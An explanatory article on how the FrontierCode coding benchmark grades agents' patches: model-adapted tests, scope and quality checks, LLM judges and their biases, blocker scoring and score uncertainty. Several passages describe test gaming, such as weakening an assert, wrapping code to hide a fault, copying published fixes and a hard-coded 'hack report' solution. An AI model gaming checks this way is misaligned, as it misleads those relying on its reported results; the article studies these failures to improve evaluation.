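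Differences in wording are harder to handle safely. To accept "not a valid price" where the author's test expects "invalid price", the model has to change the answer that the test requires. That is harmless here. But suppose `price_to_text(1200)` returns "1200", without the comma, and the model treats this as one more difference of style:

```diff
-    assert format_price(1200) == "1,200"
+    assert format_price(1200) == "1200"
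```

The function now passes even though it fails at its one task. Edits to the application code can hide faults in a similar way. If the agent's function adds an unwanted line break to every price, a model might connect it to the test through a small wrapper that strips line breaks. The test would pass, but the shop's customers would still see the fault.

A rule against changing any `assert` line would prevent the first of these mistakes, but it would also bring back the false negatives over error messages. The model therefore has to judge which differences matter for each task. For example, a missing comma is a bug in a price formatter but trivial in an internal log.

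Lu and colleagues present mutagent as a way to run "rigorous, deterministic tests on open-ended solutions". The tests may well be deterministic once the model has finished editing, but language models do not always make the same edit each time. Unless Cognition saves and reuses the edits, the same patch could pass in one run and fail in another.

Cognition hasn't published an error rate for mutagent. Its claim of 81% fewer grading errors compares FrontierCode as a whole with SWE-bench Pro, and doesn't show how often the model's edits kept a good solution from failing or let a bad one pass. Outsiders can't easily find out, because Cognition keeps the tasks secret to avoid contamination. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists version 2.0 of the benchmark, with 132 tasks, as private.

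Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), whose work Xu and Wu cite, found that tests generated after a language model has seen faulty code catch fewer faults than tests generated independently. Mutagent may have the same weakness, because its model must read the agent's code, including any faults, before it edits anything. The effect is probably weaker than when a model writes tests from scratch, though, because Mutagent starts from tests that a maintainer wrote.

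Meta's TestGen-LLM system accepts a model-written test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. *Who Verifies the Builder* reports that most candidates fail at least one of these conditions. These filters would not catch a mutagent edit that makes a test too lenient, since the weakened test would still build and pass. A more suitable filter, borrowed from mutation testing, would put a deliberate fault into the agent's solution, such as returning every price without its comma, and confirm that the adapted test fails.

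## Checks on scope, code quality and unstated requirements

FrontierCode's two remaining kinds of check examine the patch itself. The scope check limits what the agent may change, and the "prompt" check uses a language model to judge the code's quality.

### Limits on what the agent may change

Lu and colleagues want a pull request to leave unrelated files alone and avoid unnecessary refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. A task's author can combine three constraints in a scope check:

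- **Files:** which files the agent may change, must not change, or must delete.
- **Size:** a cap on the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines, or the number of files modified.
- **Semantic:** a language model checks that a change is of the right kind or stays in the right part of a file, for example inside one function.

For the comma bug, an author might allow changes to `prices.py` and the test folder, cap the patch at 30 changed lines, and ask the language model to confirm that only `parse_price` has changed within `prices.py`. A patch that edits the checkout page would break the file rule. Reformatting 40 unrelated lines would exceed the cap, even if they were all in `prices.py`. If the agent also changed how `format_price` rounds, only the language model would catch it, because the edit takes just two lines and is in an allowed file.

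The size limits suit different tasks. Replacing 100 lines with 100 new ones counts as 200 changed lines but no net growth. A cap on net growth therefore makes sense when the task is to simplify code and the maintainer welcomes large deletions. Requiring a file to be deleted is useful when new code replaces an old module, because an agent might leave the unused one in place.

File and size rules give the same answer every time, but they are crude. A cap low enough to reject forty reformatted lines might also reject thirty lines of good tests, and Lu and colleagues don't specify in the launch post whether test lines count. A list of allowed files can also reject good work. Suppose the best fix for the comma bug is a small improvement to the library's shared clean-up function, in another file. If the rule's author had only thought of editing `parse_price`, the rule would reject that fix. It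 is probably safer to list the files that no good solution would need to touch, and leave the rest to the semantic check.

### How a model grades code quality

In a prompt check, the author writes a criterion in ordinary language. A language model scores the agent's patch against it, and the patch passes if the score reaches a threshold. Lu and colleagues prefer this method for "soft" qualities, such as whether the code is readable, follows the maintainer's preferred architecture, or is idiomatic (written as experienced users of the language would write it).

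A criterion for `parse_price` could be: "The patch removes commas by calling the library's clean-up function and does not repeat its logic." Suppose the judge scores this criterion from 0 to 10, and a patch needs at least 7 to pass. A patch that simply calls the function might get 10, and one with its own copy of the logic might get 2. A patch that calls the function but needlessly repeats part of its work could get 6 in one run and 7 in another, so it would fail the first time and pass the second.

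The wording also matters because the judge reviews the diff, according to Lu and colleagues, and a one-line diff wouldn't show that a clean-up function exists elsewhere in the library. The criterion above solves this by mentioning the function. A broader question, such as whether the patch fits the rest of the project, would be hard to answer without opening other files.

Models do much of the grading. In a Hacker News discussion, Cognition's Shawn Wang, who posts as swyx, said version 1.0 has 3,000 rubric items and estimated that a model judges roughly 60% of them. That averages 20 items per task, about 12 of them judged by a model. These figures are informal, and Wang also spoke of 20 to 40 items per task, which would usually bring the total well above 3,000. It's unclear whether the 60% includes semantic scope checks and adapted tests, which also involve a model. The model-judged share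 of the score may also differ from 60%, because items carry different weights. But even if the true share is somewhat lower, FrontierCode can't be much more reliable than the model that judges it.

### How reliable model judges are

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark similar to FrontierCode, built by the data company Surge AI. It has 60 tasks with hidden rubrics written by senior engineers, with a median of 22 criteria per task. Each of three candidate model graders agreed with a human software engineer on 85 to 86% of the verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other.

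If FrontierCode's judge did equally well, it would disagree with a human reviewer on nearly two of the 12 model-judged items in an average task. Replacing the model with a person might not help, because two human reviewers would disagree about as often. The agreement percentage also sounds better than it is, because two graders who each passed 80% of criteria at random would agree 68% of the time.

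This result may not apply to FrontierCode. The sudo L7 grader can open the repository, run the code, and read notes in which the task's author points to the relevant files and lines. A judge with only a diff has less information, although its questions may also be simpler. The three models in the published comparison also don't include GPT-6 Sol, which Heiner and colleagues chose after an internal comparison, partly because it was much cheaper.

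Other research is less encouraging. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges in software engineering, concludes from earlier studies that judges can match human preferences on average, but that their decisions depend on the model, task format and prompt wording. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges asked to choose between two pieces of code were strongly influenced by their order, producing an accuracy gap of 8 to 24% for third-party models. FrontierCode should avoid this problem because its judge compares a patch with a criterion, not with another patch. But the same paper found that a model's results on established tests for judges were a poor guide to how well it predicted developers' preferences. To establish that its judge is reliable, Cognition would therefore have to compare it with maintainers on FrontierCode's own criteria, not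 just pick a model that does well on those tests.

Judges can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes how models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. In FrontierCode, such a judge would wrongly fail acceptable code, and one such error on a blocker criterion would reduce the whole score to zero.

Small differences in quality are especially hard to measure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) examined whether certain prompts, such as an instruction to write high-quality code, led models to write better code. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rated the code on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the results 0.09 to 0.14 points higher in three comparisons, but GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed none of these improvements. This difficulty matters most for vague criteria such as readability. Two good judges should seldom disagree about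 whether a patch calls a particular function, because that is much easier to judge.

Judges may also favour code that resembles their own. This bias is hard to measure, because a model that scores its own work highly may simply have done good work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score with a "gold" judgement that stands in for the true quality. If a judge gives its own patch 8 and a rival's patch 6, the gap alone doesn't show bias. But if the gold judgement of the judge's own patch is 7, the judge has overrated the patch by one point. The paper identifies writing style as one factor in this bias.

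The bias also extends to work by related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines whether judges prefer models from their own family, as when one version of Claude grades another, and cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found this preference in rubric-based grading. Written criteria therefore don't remove the problem, though specific ones presumably leave less room for it.

Knowing which model is the judge would help readers allow for any preference it has for its maker's models. Three Claude models lead the sudo L7 leaderboard, although its grader, GPT-6 Sol, is made by OpenAI. A preference for OpenAI's models might have narrowed Claude's lead but couldn't have created it. Claude also led FrontierCode at launch, but Lu and colleagues don't name the judge in the launch post, so readers can't rule out that such a preference created that lead. The post also omits the thresholds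 and how often the judge agrees with people.

In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined what nine benchmarks measure. They consider FrontierCode's rubrics a good starting point, but say researchers still need to establish whether rubric scores reflect the quality of code beyond its behaviour. They had to leave FrontierCode out of part of their analysis because its dataset isn't public. They also plan to investigate whether static analysis, which measures properties of code without running it, could supplement or replace some model judgements. Static analysis would give repeatable results for something like duplicated code, but it couldn't easily determine whether a design suits the project.

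Cognition could be more open about its grading. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) comes with its rubrics, the verdict on each criterion, the judge's prompts and a script that recomputes the validation results. Publishing all of FrontierCode's rubrics would give away the answers to its secret tasks. But Cognition could, without helping agents cheat, name the judge and report how closely its verdicts match those of maintainers on a sample of patches.

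### The LOG_WARNING requirement

Even with a reliable judge, how much each criterion should matter is still an open question. In the jsonschema task, Claude Opus 4.8 scores zero because it prints the later lines of a warning directly to `std::cerr`, while the maintainer wanted them all to go through `LOG_WARNING()`.

A minimal version of the function shows why users would see no difference:

```cpp
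inline auto LOG_WARNING() -> std::ostream & {
  std::cerr << "warning: ";
  return std::cerr;
}
```

The function prints the prefix and returns a stream, which is a channel the program can write to. The `<<` operator writes text to the stream and returns the same stream, so the programmer can add more text with another `<<`. The maintainer's version writes all the lines to whatever stream the function returns. Opus 4.8's version writes the later lines directly to `std::cerr`, which is the stream the function currently returns.

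The agent also had to avoid calling the function once per line, because each call adds a prefix. Here is what the three approaches print for a three-line warning, both now and if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file:

| Code for the warning | On screen now | On screen after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all three lines | three lines, one prefix | nothing |
| One call, then `std::cerr` twice | three lines, one prefix | the last two lines |
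| Three calls | three lines, three prefixes | nothing |

A hidden test that compares the printed text would reject the three calls but accept the mixture. Searching the code for `std::cerr` wouldn't work well if the program also uses that stream for ordinary error messages. But a language model could easily recognise the mixture from a written description, so a prompt check would suit this requirement.

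There is a good case for blocking the merge over this mixture. The task was to "encapsulate" the warnings, so that one function controls how the program prints them. With Opus 4.8's patch, anyone who changes that function must also find all the warning text that bypasses it, and tests of the current output won't reveal what they have missed. Other contributors may also copy the pattern. A maintainer who asked for encapsulation and got it only for the first line of each warning can reasonably require changes before merging.

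Like FrontierCode, sudo L7 can fail code that works. Of its 1,287 criteria, 374 can fail an attempt, and 203 of those are not about functional correctness.

On the other hand, the harm depends on a future change that may never happen, and the repair would take a few minutes. Lu and colleagues also describe the maintainer's version as the "idiomatic" one, and they count code style and readability as qualities that wouldn't necessarily block a merge, so another maintainer could have made the same requirement a non-blocker. The Context's *FrontierCode*, a commentary on the benchmark, says more generally that other maintainers or projects would have different blockers and weights.

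The blocker seems justified as a test of whether this maintainer would merge the patch today. It is harder to justify as a measure of the patch's quality, because an agent that did nothing would also get zero. A heavily weighted non-blocker would have lowered the score substantially while still giving credit for the rest of the patch.

Heiner and colleagues use four levels of severity. An attempt fails if it misses a "crux" or "critical" criterion. A "major" fault might ruin the work but doesn't fail it automatically, and a "minor" one rarely matters. The `LOG_WARNING()` requirement would fit under "major". Their grader gives its verdict without being shown the criterion's severity. This keeps the consequences from influencing the verdict, and it lets the researchers recalculate the results under a different rule without regrading. Cognition could use its stored verdicts in the same way to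 show how many runs fail only because of a disputed blocker.

### Thoroughness criteria

The mixed warnings would cause trouble only after a later change. In version 2.0, Cognition emphasised thoroughness criteria, which cover correctness requirements that an agent can infer from the prompt and the code. If the agent neglects one of these requirements, the program is already faulty.

One of Cognition's examples is a bug that the prompt reports in one code path, or route through the program, when a sibling path contains the same bug. A thorough agent fixes both. In the shop library, that could look like this:

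```python
def parse_price(text):
    return int(text)

def parse_refund(text):
    return -int(text)
```

A user reports that `parse_price` crashes on "1,200". `parse_refund` crashes on the same text, but the user hasn't tried to enter a refund yet. If the agent fixes only the first function, it has done what the user literally asked, but the user will have to report the other crash later. A hidden test can catch this without a model by calling `parse_refund("1,200")` and checking for -1200.

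Cognition also wants these criteria to catch patches that appear to do what the prompt asks but introduce serious faults. Suppose the library has an import tool for files in which commas separate prices. The tool relies on `parse_price` to reject "1,200", which in these files means two prices, 1 and 200. Once the function accepts commas, the tool silently reads them as a single price of 1200. To prevent this, the agent would need to check what else uses the function before changing it. A quarter of Heiner and colleagues' criteria belong to a similar category, "dodged bullet", for avoiding plausible mistakes such as breaking a neighbouring feature.

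Some unstated requirements apply regardless of the existing code. Heiner and colleagues give the example of a password manager that has every feature the user requested but displays the saved passwords in plain text. Almost everyone would reject that program, though few people would think to forbid this in a prompt.

Thoroughness criteria can be hard to tell apart from unfair tests. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it objected to the SymPy task whose tests covered three bugs although the description mentioned only one. A test of `parse_refund` also covers a bug that the prompt doesn't mention. Such a test is fair if a capable agent could be expected to find the bug, which is a matter of degree. `parse_refund` is directly below `parse_price` and contains almost the same line. Missing the second bug would be more excusable if it were in another folder, in code that looked quite different.

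### Fixing enough without changing too much

Thoroughness criteria reward agents for looking beyond the literal request, while scope checks penalise them for changing too much. The two needn't conflict within a task, because the same author writes both. In the refund example, the author could test both functions, cap the patch at 30 changed lines and forbid new source files. Four possible patches would then fare as follows:

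| Patch | Test of `parse_refund` | Scope check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes `parse_price` only | fails | passes |
| Fixes both functions where they are | passes | passes |
| Fixes both and reformats the whole file | passes | fails |
| Moves the shared logic into a new file | passes | fails |

But the agent can't see these rules, so it has to guess which changes the author allows. Reformatting the file is clearly unnecessary, but the new shared file is debatable. Some maintainers would welcome it because it would keep the two functions from diverging again, while others would say this refactoring belongs in a separate pull request.

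Fixing every copy of a bug isn't always right, either. One copy might be in an old module that the maintainers are about to remove, or in code from another project that they keep identical to the original. Changing those files could get a pull request rejected. Since both correctness and scope criteria can be blockers, an agent can score zero for doing too little or too much.

Heiner and colleagues built this tension into sudo L7. Agents earn credit in its "hazard" cases for raising a problem that the request didn't mention, and in its "restraint" cases for doing only what is necessary. An agent can raise a problem without changing any code, because the grader also reads its final report. They point out that FrontierCode's criteria, by contrast, apply only to the patch. Suppose an agent fixes `parse_price`, tells the user that `parse_refund` has the same bug, and offers to fix it in a separate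 pull request. A maintainer who likes to review one fix at a time might consider that ideal, but in FrontierCode the patch would still fail the test of `parse_refund`, and the message would earn no credit.

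## How the checks become a score

Every check on a patch, even the prompt check, ends in a pass or a fail. FrontierCode then combines the roughly 20 results for each patch into one number, and several thousand of those numbers into the percentage on the leaderboard.

### Blockers and non-blockers

A task's author gives each criterion a weight and marks it as a blocker if failing it would stop a merge. Lu and colleagues count correctness checks as blockers, along with some requirements on performance and scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style, readability and type safety (protection against mixing up types of data, such as text and numbers). A maintainer might object to flaws in these but wouldn't necessarily reject a patch over them.

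A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weight of the criteria it passes, divided by the total weight. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $p_i$ is 1 when the patch passes it and 0 when it fails, then:

$$
\text{score} =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if any blocker fails} \\[4pt]
\dfrac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of runs that clear every blocker, which ignores the weights.

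The formula involves some interpretation. Lu and colleagues call the score a "weighted aggregate" of the rubric items a patch passes, and dividing by the total weight is the obvious way to get a percentage from that. Their description doesn't settle whether blockers carry weight themselves or only act as a gate. An invented rubric for the comma bug shows why this matters. It has 20 points, half of them on blockers, and grades three patches:

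| Criterion | Weight | Incomplete patch | Bare patch | Clean patch |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Blocker: hidden comma tests pass | 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| Blocker: existing tests still pass | 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| Blocker: `parse_refund` works too | 2 | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Blocker: no unrelated files changed | 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| New test fails on the old code | 3 | pass | fail | pass |
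| Reuses the shared clean-up function | 3 | pass | fail | pass |
| Readable code | 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Type annotations | 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| **Score if blockers carry weight** | | **0%** | **60%** | **100%** |
| **Score if only non-blockers do** | | **0%** | **20%** | **100%** |

The incomplete patch is well written and earns 18 of the 20 points, but it scores zero because it leaves refunds broken. The bare patch repeats existing logic and adds no useful test, but it passes every blocker, so a maintainer would presumably merge it, if reluctantly. It scores 60% if blockers carry weight and 20% if they don't. Blockers probably carry weight, since Lu and colleagues refer to all the items a patch passes.

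Under a plain weighted average without the zero rule, an agent that changed nothing would earn 4 of the 20 points here, because it would break no existing tests and touch no unrelated files. The zero rule also fits the decision that FrontierCode tries to predict, since a maintainer has to accept or reject a pull request as a whole. The drawback, as with the `LOG_WARNING()` patch, is that nearly finished work earns no more than an empty patch.

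### How little the non-blockers change the score

Failed runs score zero, so a model's published score divided by its pass rate is the average score of its passing runs. That average gives some idea of how much the non-blockers matter in practice.

Digital Applied (2026) lists both figures for three models on Diamond, citing Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Fable 5. Cognition (2026) gave both figures for Claude Sonnet 5 on Extended in a post on X.

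| Model and task set | Score | Pass rate | Average score of a passing run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Diamond | 29.3% | 30.2% | about 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Diamond | 13.4% | 14.5% | about 92% |
| GPT-5.5, Diamond | 5.7% | 6.4% | about 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Extended | 53.8% | 57.6% | about 93% |

Of the 86.6 points that Opus 4.8 missed on Diamond, failed blockers account for 85.5 and non-blockers for 1.1, so a patch that clears the blockers gets nearly full marks. This may be because an agent careful enough to satisfy every blocker usually writes tidy code as well, or because the non-blockers are easy or carry little weight, but the totals don't show which.

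Either way, the score is close to a pass rate, and how the authors weight style against readability barely affects it. A code-quality requirement has a large effect only if its author made it a blocker, as the jsonschema maintainer did with `LOG_WARNING()`.

### How blockers compound

A patch has to pass all its blockers, so small chances of failure add up quickly. If a task has $k$ blockers and an agent passes each independently with probability $q$, its chance of passing the task is $q^k$.

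| Chance of passing each blocker | Ten blockers | Fourteen blockers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 99% | 90% | 87% |
| 95% | 60% | 49% |
| 90% | 35% | 23% |
| 80% | 11% | 4% |

An agent with a 90% chance of clearing each blocker would fail about two-thirds of tasks with ten independent blockers, so a low score can be consistent with a high success rate on individual blockers. If Diamond tasks had ten independent blockers each, Opus 4.8's pass rate of 14.5% would mean that it cleared about 82% of individual blockers, and Fable 5's 30.2% would mean that it cleared about 89%. Under that assumption, a fairly modest improvement on each blocker would be enough to double the pass rate.

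Real blockers are correlated. A patch that crashes on every input fails several at once, and an agent that has understood the task will probably pass most of them. When failures cluster, more patches have none, so the true pass rate would be higher than the table shows. In the extreme case, where an agent passes either all the blockers or none, a 90% chance of passing each one means a 90% chance of passing the task, however many blockers there are.

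Cognition says the tasks in version 2.0 include 43% more blocking criteria, which is close to going from ten blockers to fourteen. A rough calculation shows how much of the drop in scores the extra blockers could explain. If they were as hard as the old ones and independent of them, a pass rate $P$ would become about $P^{1.43}$. If scores are treated as pass rates, Claude Opus 5.5 would fall from 54.6% on version 1.1 to about 42%, and the open model Kimi K3 from 44.2% to about 31%. Their actual scores on version 2.0 are 45.5% and 17.7%.

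Extra blockers alone could therefore explain all of Opus 5.5's drop, but not all of Kimi K3's. The calculation overstates their effect because it treats all tasks as equally hard, whereas extra blockers make little difference to a task that an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Something else must also have lowered Kimi K3's score, such as the larger changes that the new tasks require or new blockers that are harder than the old ones.

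Grading errors compound too. If the grader wrongly fails a good patch on 2% of blockers, 18% of flawless patches would score zero with ten independent blockers, and 25% with fourteen. Wrongly passing a blocker does less damage to a strict benchmark, because a patch with three serious faults passes only if the grader misses all three. Adding blockers therefore tends to let fewer bad patches through but reject more good ones, unless the individual checks also become more accurate.

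### From single runs to a model's score

A language model's output varies from run to run, so Cognition runs each model five times on every task. Suppose a model writes two incomplete patches, one bare patch and two clean patches for the comma bug. With weighted blockers, they score 0%, 0%, 60%, 100% and 100%. The model's average for the task is 52%, and its pass rate is 60%. Averaging over all the tasks in a set gives the model's score on that set.

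Epoch AI calls this method "mean@5". It is easy to confuse with "pass@5", which usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Cognition's Shawn Wang used the term "pass@5" in the Hacker News discussion of the launch. A model that solves a task 20% of the time would average 20% under mean@5 but 67% under pass@5. The mean is more useful to someone who will submit the agent's first attempt, since picking the good patch out of five would require reviewing them.

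Cognition repeats all this at every reasoning effort the model offers, then reports the result from the highest-scoring setting. A model with five settings gets 25 runs of each task, or 3,750 runs on Extended. According to the launch post, Cognition picks one best setting per model, which raises the score much less than picking the best setting for each task would.

### How uncertain the score is

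Diamond has only 50 tasks, and another 50 of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured average and the one that unlimited data would give. For $n$ tasks with five runs each, it is:

$$
\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+4\rho}{5n}}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of scores across single runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If $\rho$ is 0, runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, so all 250 runs count as separate evidence. If $\rho$ is 1, a model gets the same score on a task every time, so the four extra runs of each task add no information.

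Opus 4.8 passed 14.5% of its Diamond runs and averaged about 92% on those, which makes $\sigma$ about 33 percentage points. The standard error of its 13.4% score is then 2.1 points if $\rho$ is 0, 3.6 points if $\rho$ is 0.5, and 4.6 points if $\rho$ is 1. With $\rho$ at 0.5, a 95% range of about two standard errors either way would run from about 6% to 21%.

The launch charts had no error bars, and Latent Space lists questions about variance and reproducibility among the public reactions. When a Hacker News commenter asked about the error bars, Wang replied that each of Diamond's 50 problems has 20 to 40 rubric items, and that reasonable confidence intervals would take 50 or more runs.

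One failed blocker overrides all the other verdicts, and passing runs score nearly full marks, so most runs amount to a single yes or no. Using forty criteria per task makes that answer better informed, but it doesn't make one task as informative as forty. The point about rubric items would hold if the score were a plain average of them.

Running each task more times would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. With $\rho$ at 0.5, going from five runs per task to 50 would cut the standard error of Opus 4.8's score on these particular 50 tasks from about 1.5 points to 0.5. The standard error for how well it does on this kind of work in general also depends on the choice of tasks, and would fall only from 3.6 points to 3.3. Doubling the number of tasks, with five runs each, would bring it down to 2.5 with a fifth as many runs in total, but each new task takes its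 author more than 40 hours.

The problem persists with larger sets. Main has twice as many tasks as Diamond, but scores near 50% vary more from run to run than scores near 13%, so the standard error is again roughly two to five points. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which announces a newer Cognition model, advertises the model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1 Main as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's 50.9%. Both models attempted the same tasks, so some of the uncertainty cancels out in the comparison, but with $\rho$ at 0.5, variation between runs alone would still give the gap a standard error of about two points. The result is good evidence that the models are close, but it gives almost no indication of which is better.

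### Taking the best effort setting

Another commenter asked whether reporting the best setting inflates scores, especially for models with more settings. In principle it does. If a model performs equally well at five settings, the five measured averages will still differ by chance, and Cognition will report the highest.

The size of the bias depends on the noise between runs, since every setting faces the same tasks. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest score among five equally good settings averages 1.16 standard errors above their true score, and the higher of two averages 0.56 above. At a run-to-run standard error of 1.5 points, as in the Diamond example, taking the highest score would add about 1.7 points with five settings and about 0.8 with two. The bias shrinks if one setting is much better than the rest, because that setting then scores highest even without luck.

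Noise seems to affect the ordering of effort settings. A Hacker News reader noticed that Opus 4.8 scored 8.2% at low effort but 5.9% at medium, apparently on Diamond. More thinking might hurt on some tasks, but chance could easily produce a reversal of that size. For GPT-5.5, the launch post lists 6.3% on Diamond at the best setting, while Digital Applied lists 5.7%, apparently at the "xhigh" setting.

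Wang answered that he had charted the results internally and was satisfied that the method did not meaningfully bias the rankings. He jokingly summed this up as "trust me bro" and conceded that Cognition could have done more runs. He also pointed out that the launch post let readers explore the results at each setting.

His conclusion is plausible for the larger gaps. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by about seven points on Diamond, which a bias of a point or two couldn't explain, though a bias that size could reorder models a point apart. Cognition could remove the bias with little extra work by choosing each model's best setting from the existing runs, then running that setting five more times and reporting only the new results.

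Some readers also complained that effort settings aren't comparable between companies. One company's "medium" may involve far more reasoning than another's, and the best setting is often expensive. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process and companies charge for) than Opus 4.8. Reporting the best setting suits readers who want the best patch at any price. For everyone else, Cognition also plots scores against cost, which in version 2.0 is the average price of a run at each model maker's list prices.

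### The software around the model

A language model can open files and run tests only through an agent harness, the software that gives it tools and passes their results back. Wang said the launch results came from each lab's "house" harness, with GPT models running in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code. For version 1.1, Epoch AI also lists Cognition's Devin and mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness that can run models that don't have their own.

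A FrontierCode score reflects both the model and its harness. If Codex were better than Claude Code at finding relevant files, GPT models would score higher for reasons unrelated to the models. Using one harness for every model wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because labs may train models on the tools in their own harnesses, and a model trained to edit files one way can make mistakes when it has to use another. Testing each model in its own lab's harness also matches how many customers use it.

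Wang thought people overstate how much a model benefits from running in its own lab's harness. He said Cognition had seen each model do better in some outside harness, and that labs selling access to their models have good reason to make them work well elsewhere. If he is right, a lab's own harness isn't always the best one, and the reported scores could understate what some models can do. Epoch AI's published data includes the harness and effort setting used for each score.

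### The internet rule and other changes in version 1.1

Agents with internet access can look up documentation, as human programmers do, but they can also copy a published solution. Agents did this on SWE-bench Pro, and their scores fell when Cursor, which makes a coding tool, restricted their access.

Epoch AI describes a rule on internet use in version 1.1 of FrontierCode. Under this rule, an agent fixing `parse_price` could read Python's documentation for `replace`. But a run flagged for opening the project's merged fix would score zero, as it would for failing a blocker.

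Allowing internet access makes the test more realistic, since a contributor may need the manual for an unfamiliar library. It also makes grading more complicated, because the score depends on classifying each run correctly. A copied solution that goes unnoticed earns full credit, while a strict reading of the rule could deny credit for an honest solution if the agent came across a discussion of the bug while searching for an error message. Because Main has 500 runs per setting, one wrongly flagged run lowers a score on Main by at most 0.2 points, but a model that habitually searches widely could lose several points.

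The rule also can't stop a model from reproducing a fix it remembers from training. Only the corrected reference solutions offer some protection against this.

Cognition probably changed more than the internet rule. On 30 June, it warned that the models' relative rankings might shift slightly with "coming adjustments to FrontierCode", and eight days later Pan and colleagues reported version 1.1 results. Opus 4.8's score on Main had risen from 34.3% to 46.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 25.5%, Digital Applied's figure for version 1.0, to 43.0%. Opus 4.8's lead therefore fell from 8.8 points to 3.5.

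Giving more runs a zero can't raise a score, so the increase must have another source, unless version 1.0 restricted internet access so tightly that the new rule gave agents more freedom. Cognition might have relaxed or corrected some criteria, clarified prompts, or changed which 100 tasks make up Main. Pan and colleagues label their results as pass rates, which are slightly higher than scores, but the difference is too small to explain rises of 12 and 17 points.

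Results can also move a little within a version. Pan and colleagues reported a score of 42.3% for Cognition's own SWE-1.7 on version 1.1 Main in July, while Cognition listed it at 42.0% in September. That difference is far smaller than the standard error. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, however, the scores of unchanged models jumped by several times the standard error.

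## How the rubrics are checked for grading errors

One wrong verdict on a blocker can reduce a good patch's score to zero, so Cognition has each task's author try to break the rubric before anyone uses it to grade a model. Other people then review the result for bad patches that pass and good patches that fail. They also check whether a worse patch can score higher than a better one, a fault that pass/fail tests can't have.

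### Why a rubric is harder to check than a test

To check a pass/fail grader, someone reads a patch, decides whether it is correct, and compares that judgment with the grader's verdict. If the two differ, the tests need fixing. Lu and colleagues point out that this isn't enough for a rubric, because two correct patches can deserve different scores. The checker has to compare several solutions to the same task and see whether the better ones score higher.

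The invented rubric for the comma bug gave three of its 20 points for reusing the shared clean-up function and two for type annotations. If the author had swapped those weights, a patch that reuses the function but has no annotations would score 85%, while one that copies the logic but has annotations would score 90%. Most maintainers would prefer the first patch. Each individual verdict would still be right, so nobody would notice the problem by examining either patch alone.

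Badly chosen weights have a limited effect on scores because patches that pass the blockers get nearly full marks. Comparing patches can also expose a badly chosen blocker. If a maintainer prefers a patch that scores zero to one that scores 60%, either the criterion the first patch failed shouldn't be a blocker or the second patch has a serious fault that no blocker covers.

### The author's own checks

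The rubric's author first writes down the reason for each criterion. This should mainly reduce false negatives. For example, an author who can't explain why the rubric requires the exact words "invalid price" will probably drop that requirement. This step does little against false positives, because it doesn't reveal criteria that are missing from the rubric.

The next step, the "hack report", looks for both kinds of error. The author first plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. For the comma bug, that could be:

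```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text == "1,200":
        return 1200
    return int(text)
```

If the only hidden test uses "1,200", this passes, and the author needs to test other prices too. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, such as one that changes the shared clean-up function in another file. If the scope check rejects it, the rubric is too rigid.

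A hack that works shows that the rubric has a gap, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there are no gaps. An author who forgot that the shop's import tool relies on `parse_price` won't think of a patch that breaks the tool. Cognition therefore also asks Devin to find new ways to hack the rubric. An agent can easily try many ideas, and its shortcuts are probably similar to those of the agents that will later take the test. From the description, Devin seems to look only for bad solutions that pass, so the author still has to look for good ones that are unfairly rejected.

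*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which audits a collection of coding tasks called SWE-Gym, also requires a working example to prove a grading error, not just a model's opinion. To show that a task's tests are too strict, the auditing model must write a different fix and run the tests to confirm that they reject it. To show that the tests are too weak, it must find a counterexample that exposes a faulty patch. Language models also decide whether the rejected fix was reasonable. FrontierCode leaves that decision to a maintainer, who knows the project far better but is comparing the alternative with their own solution.

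Calibration follows the hack report. The author writes four distinct solutions whose scores should spread across the range from 0 to 100%. For the comma bug, they could be a patch that leaves refunds broken (0%), the bare patch from the earlier table (60%), a patch that reuses the clean-up function but adds no test (85%), and the clean patch (100%). Calibration is the most direct check of whether the rubric ranks solutions in the right order. If the bare patch scored higher than the one that reuses the function, the author would need to change the weights. If three of the four scored zero, the rubric would probably have too many blockers.

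The author, however, writes these solutions to hit target scores on a rubric they can see, so the scores are likely to come out in the right order. The check would be more convincing if a second maintainer ranked a set of patches without seeing the rubric and Cognition compared that ranking with the scores. It would also be better to use agents' patches than patches a person wrote to score 60%. Most runs in the published results score either zero or close to full marks, and calibration does little to show whether the line between those two groups is in the right place.

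### Review by other people

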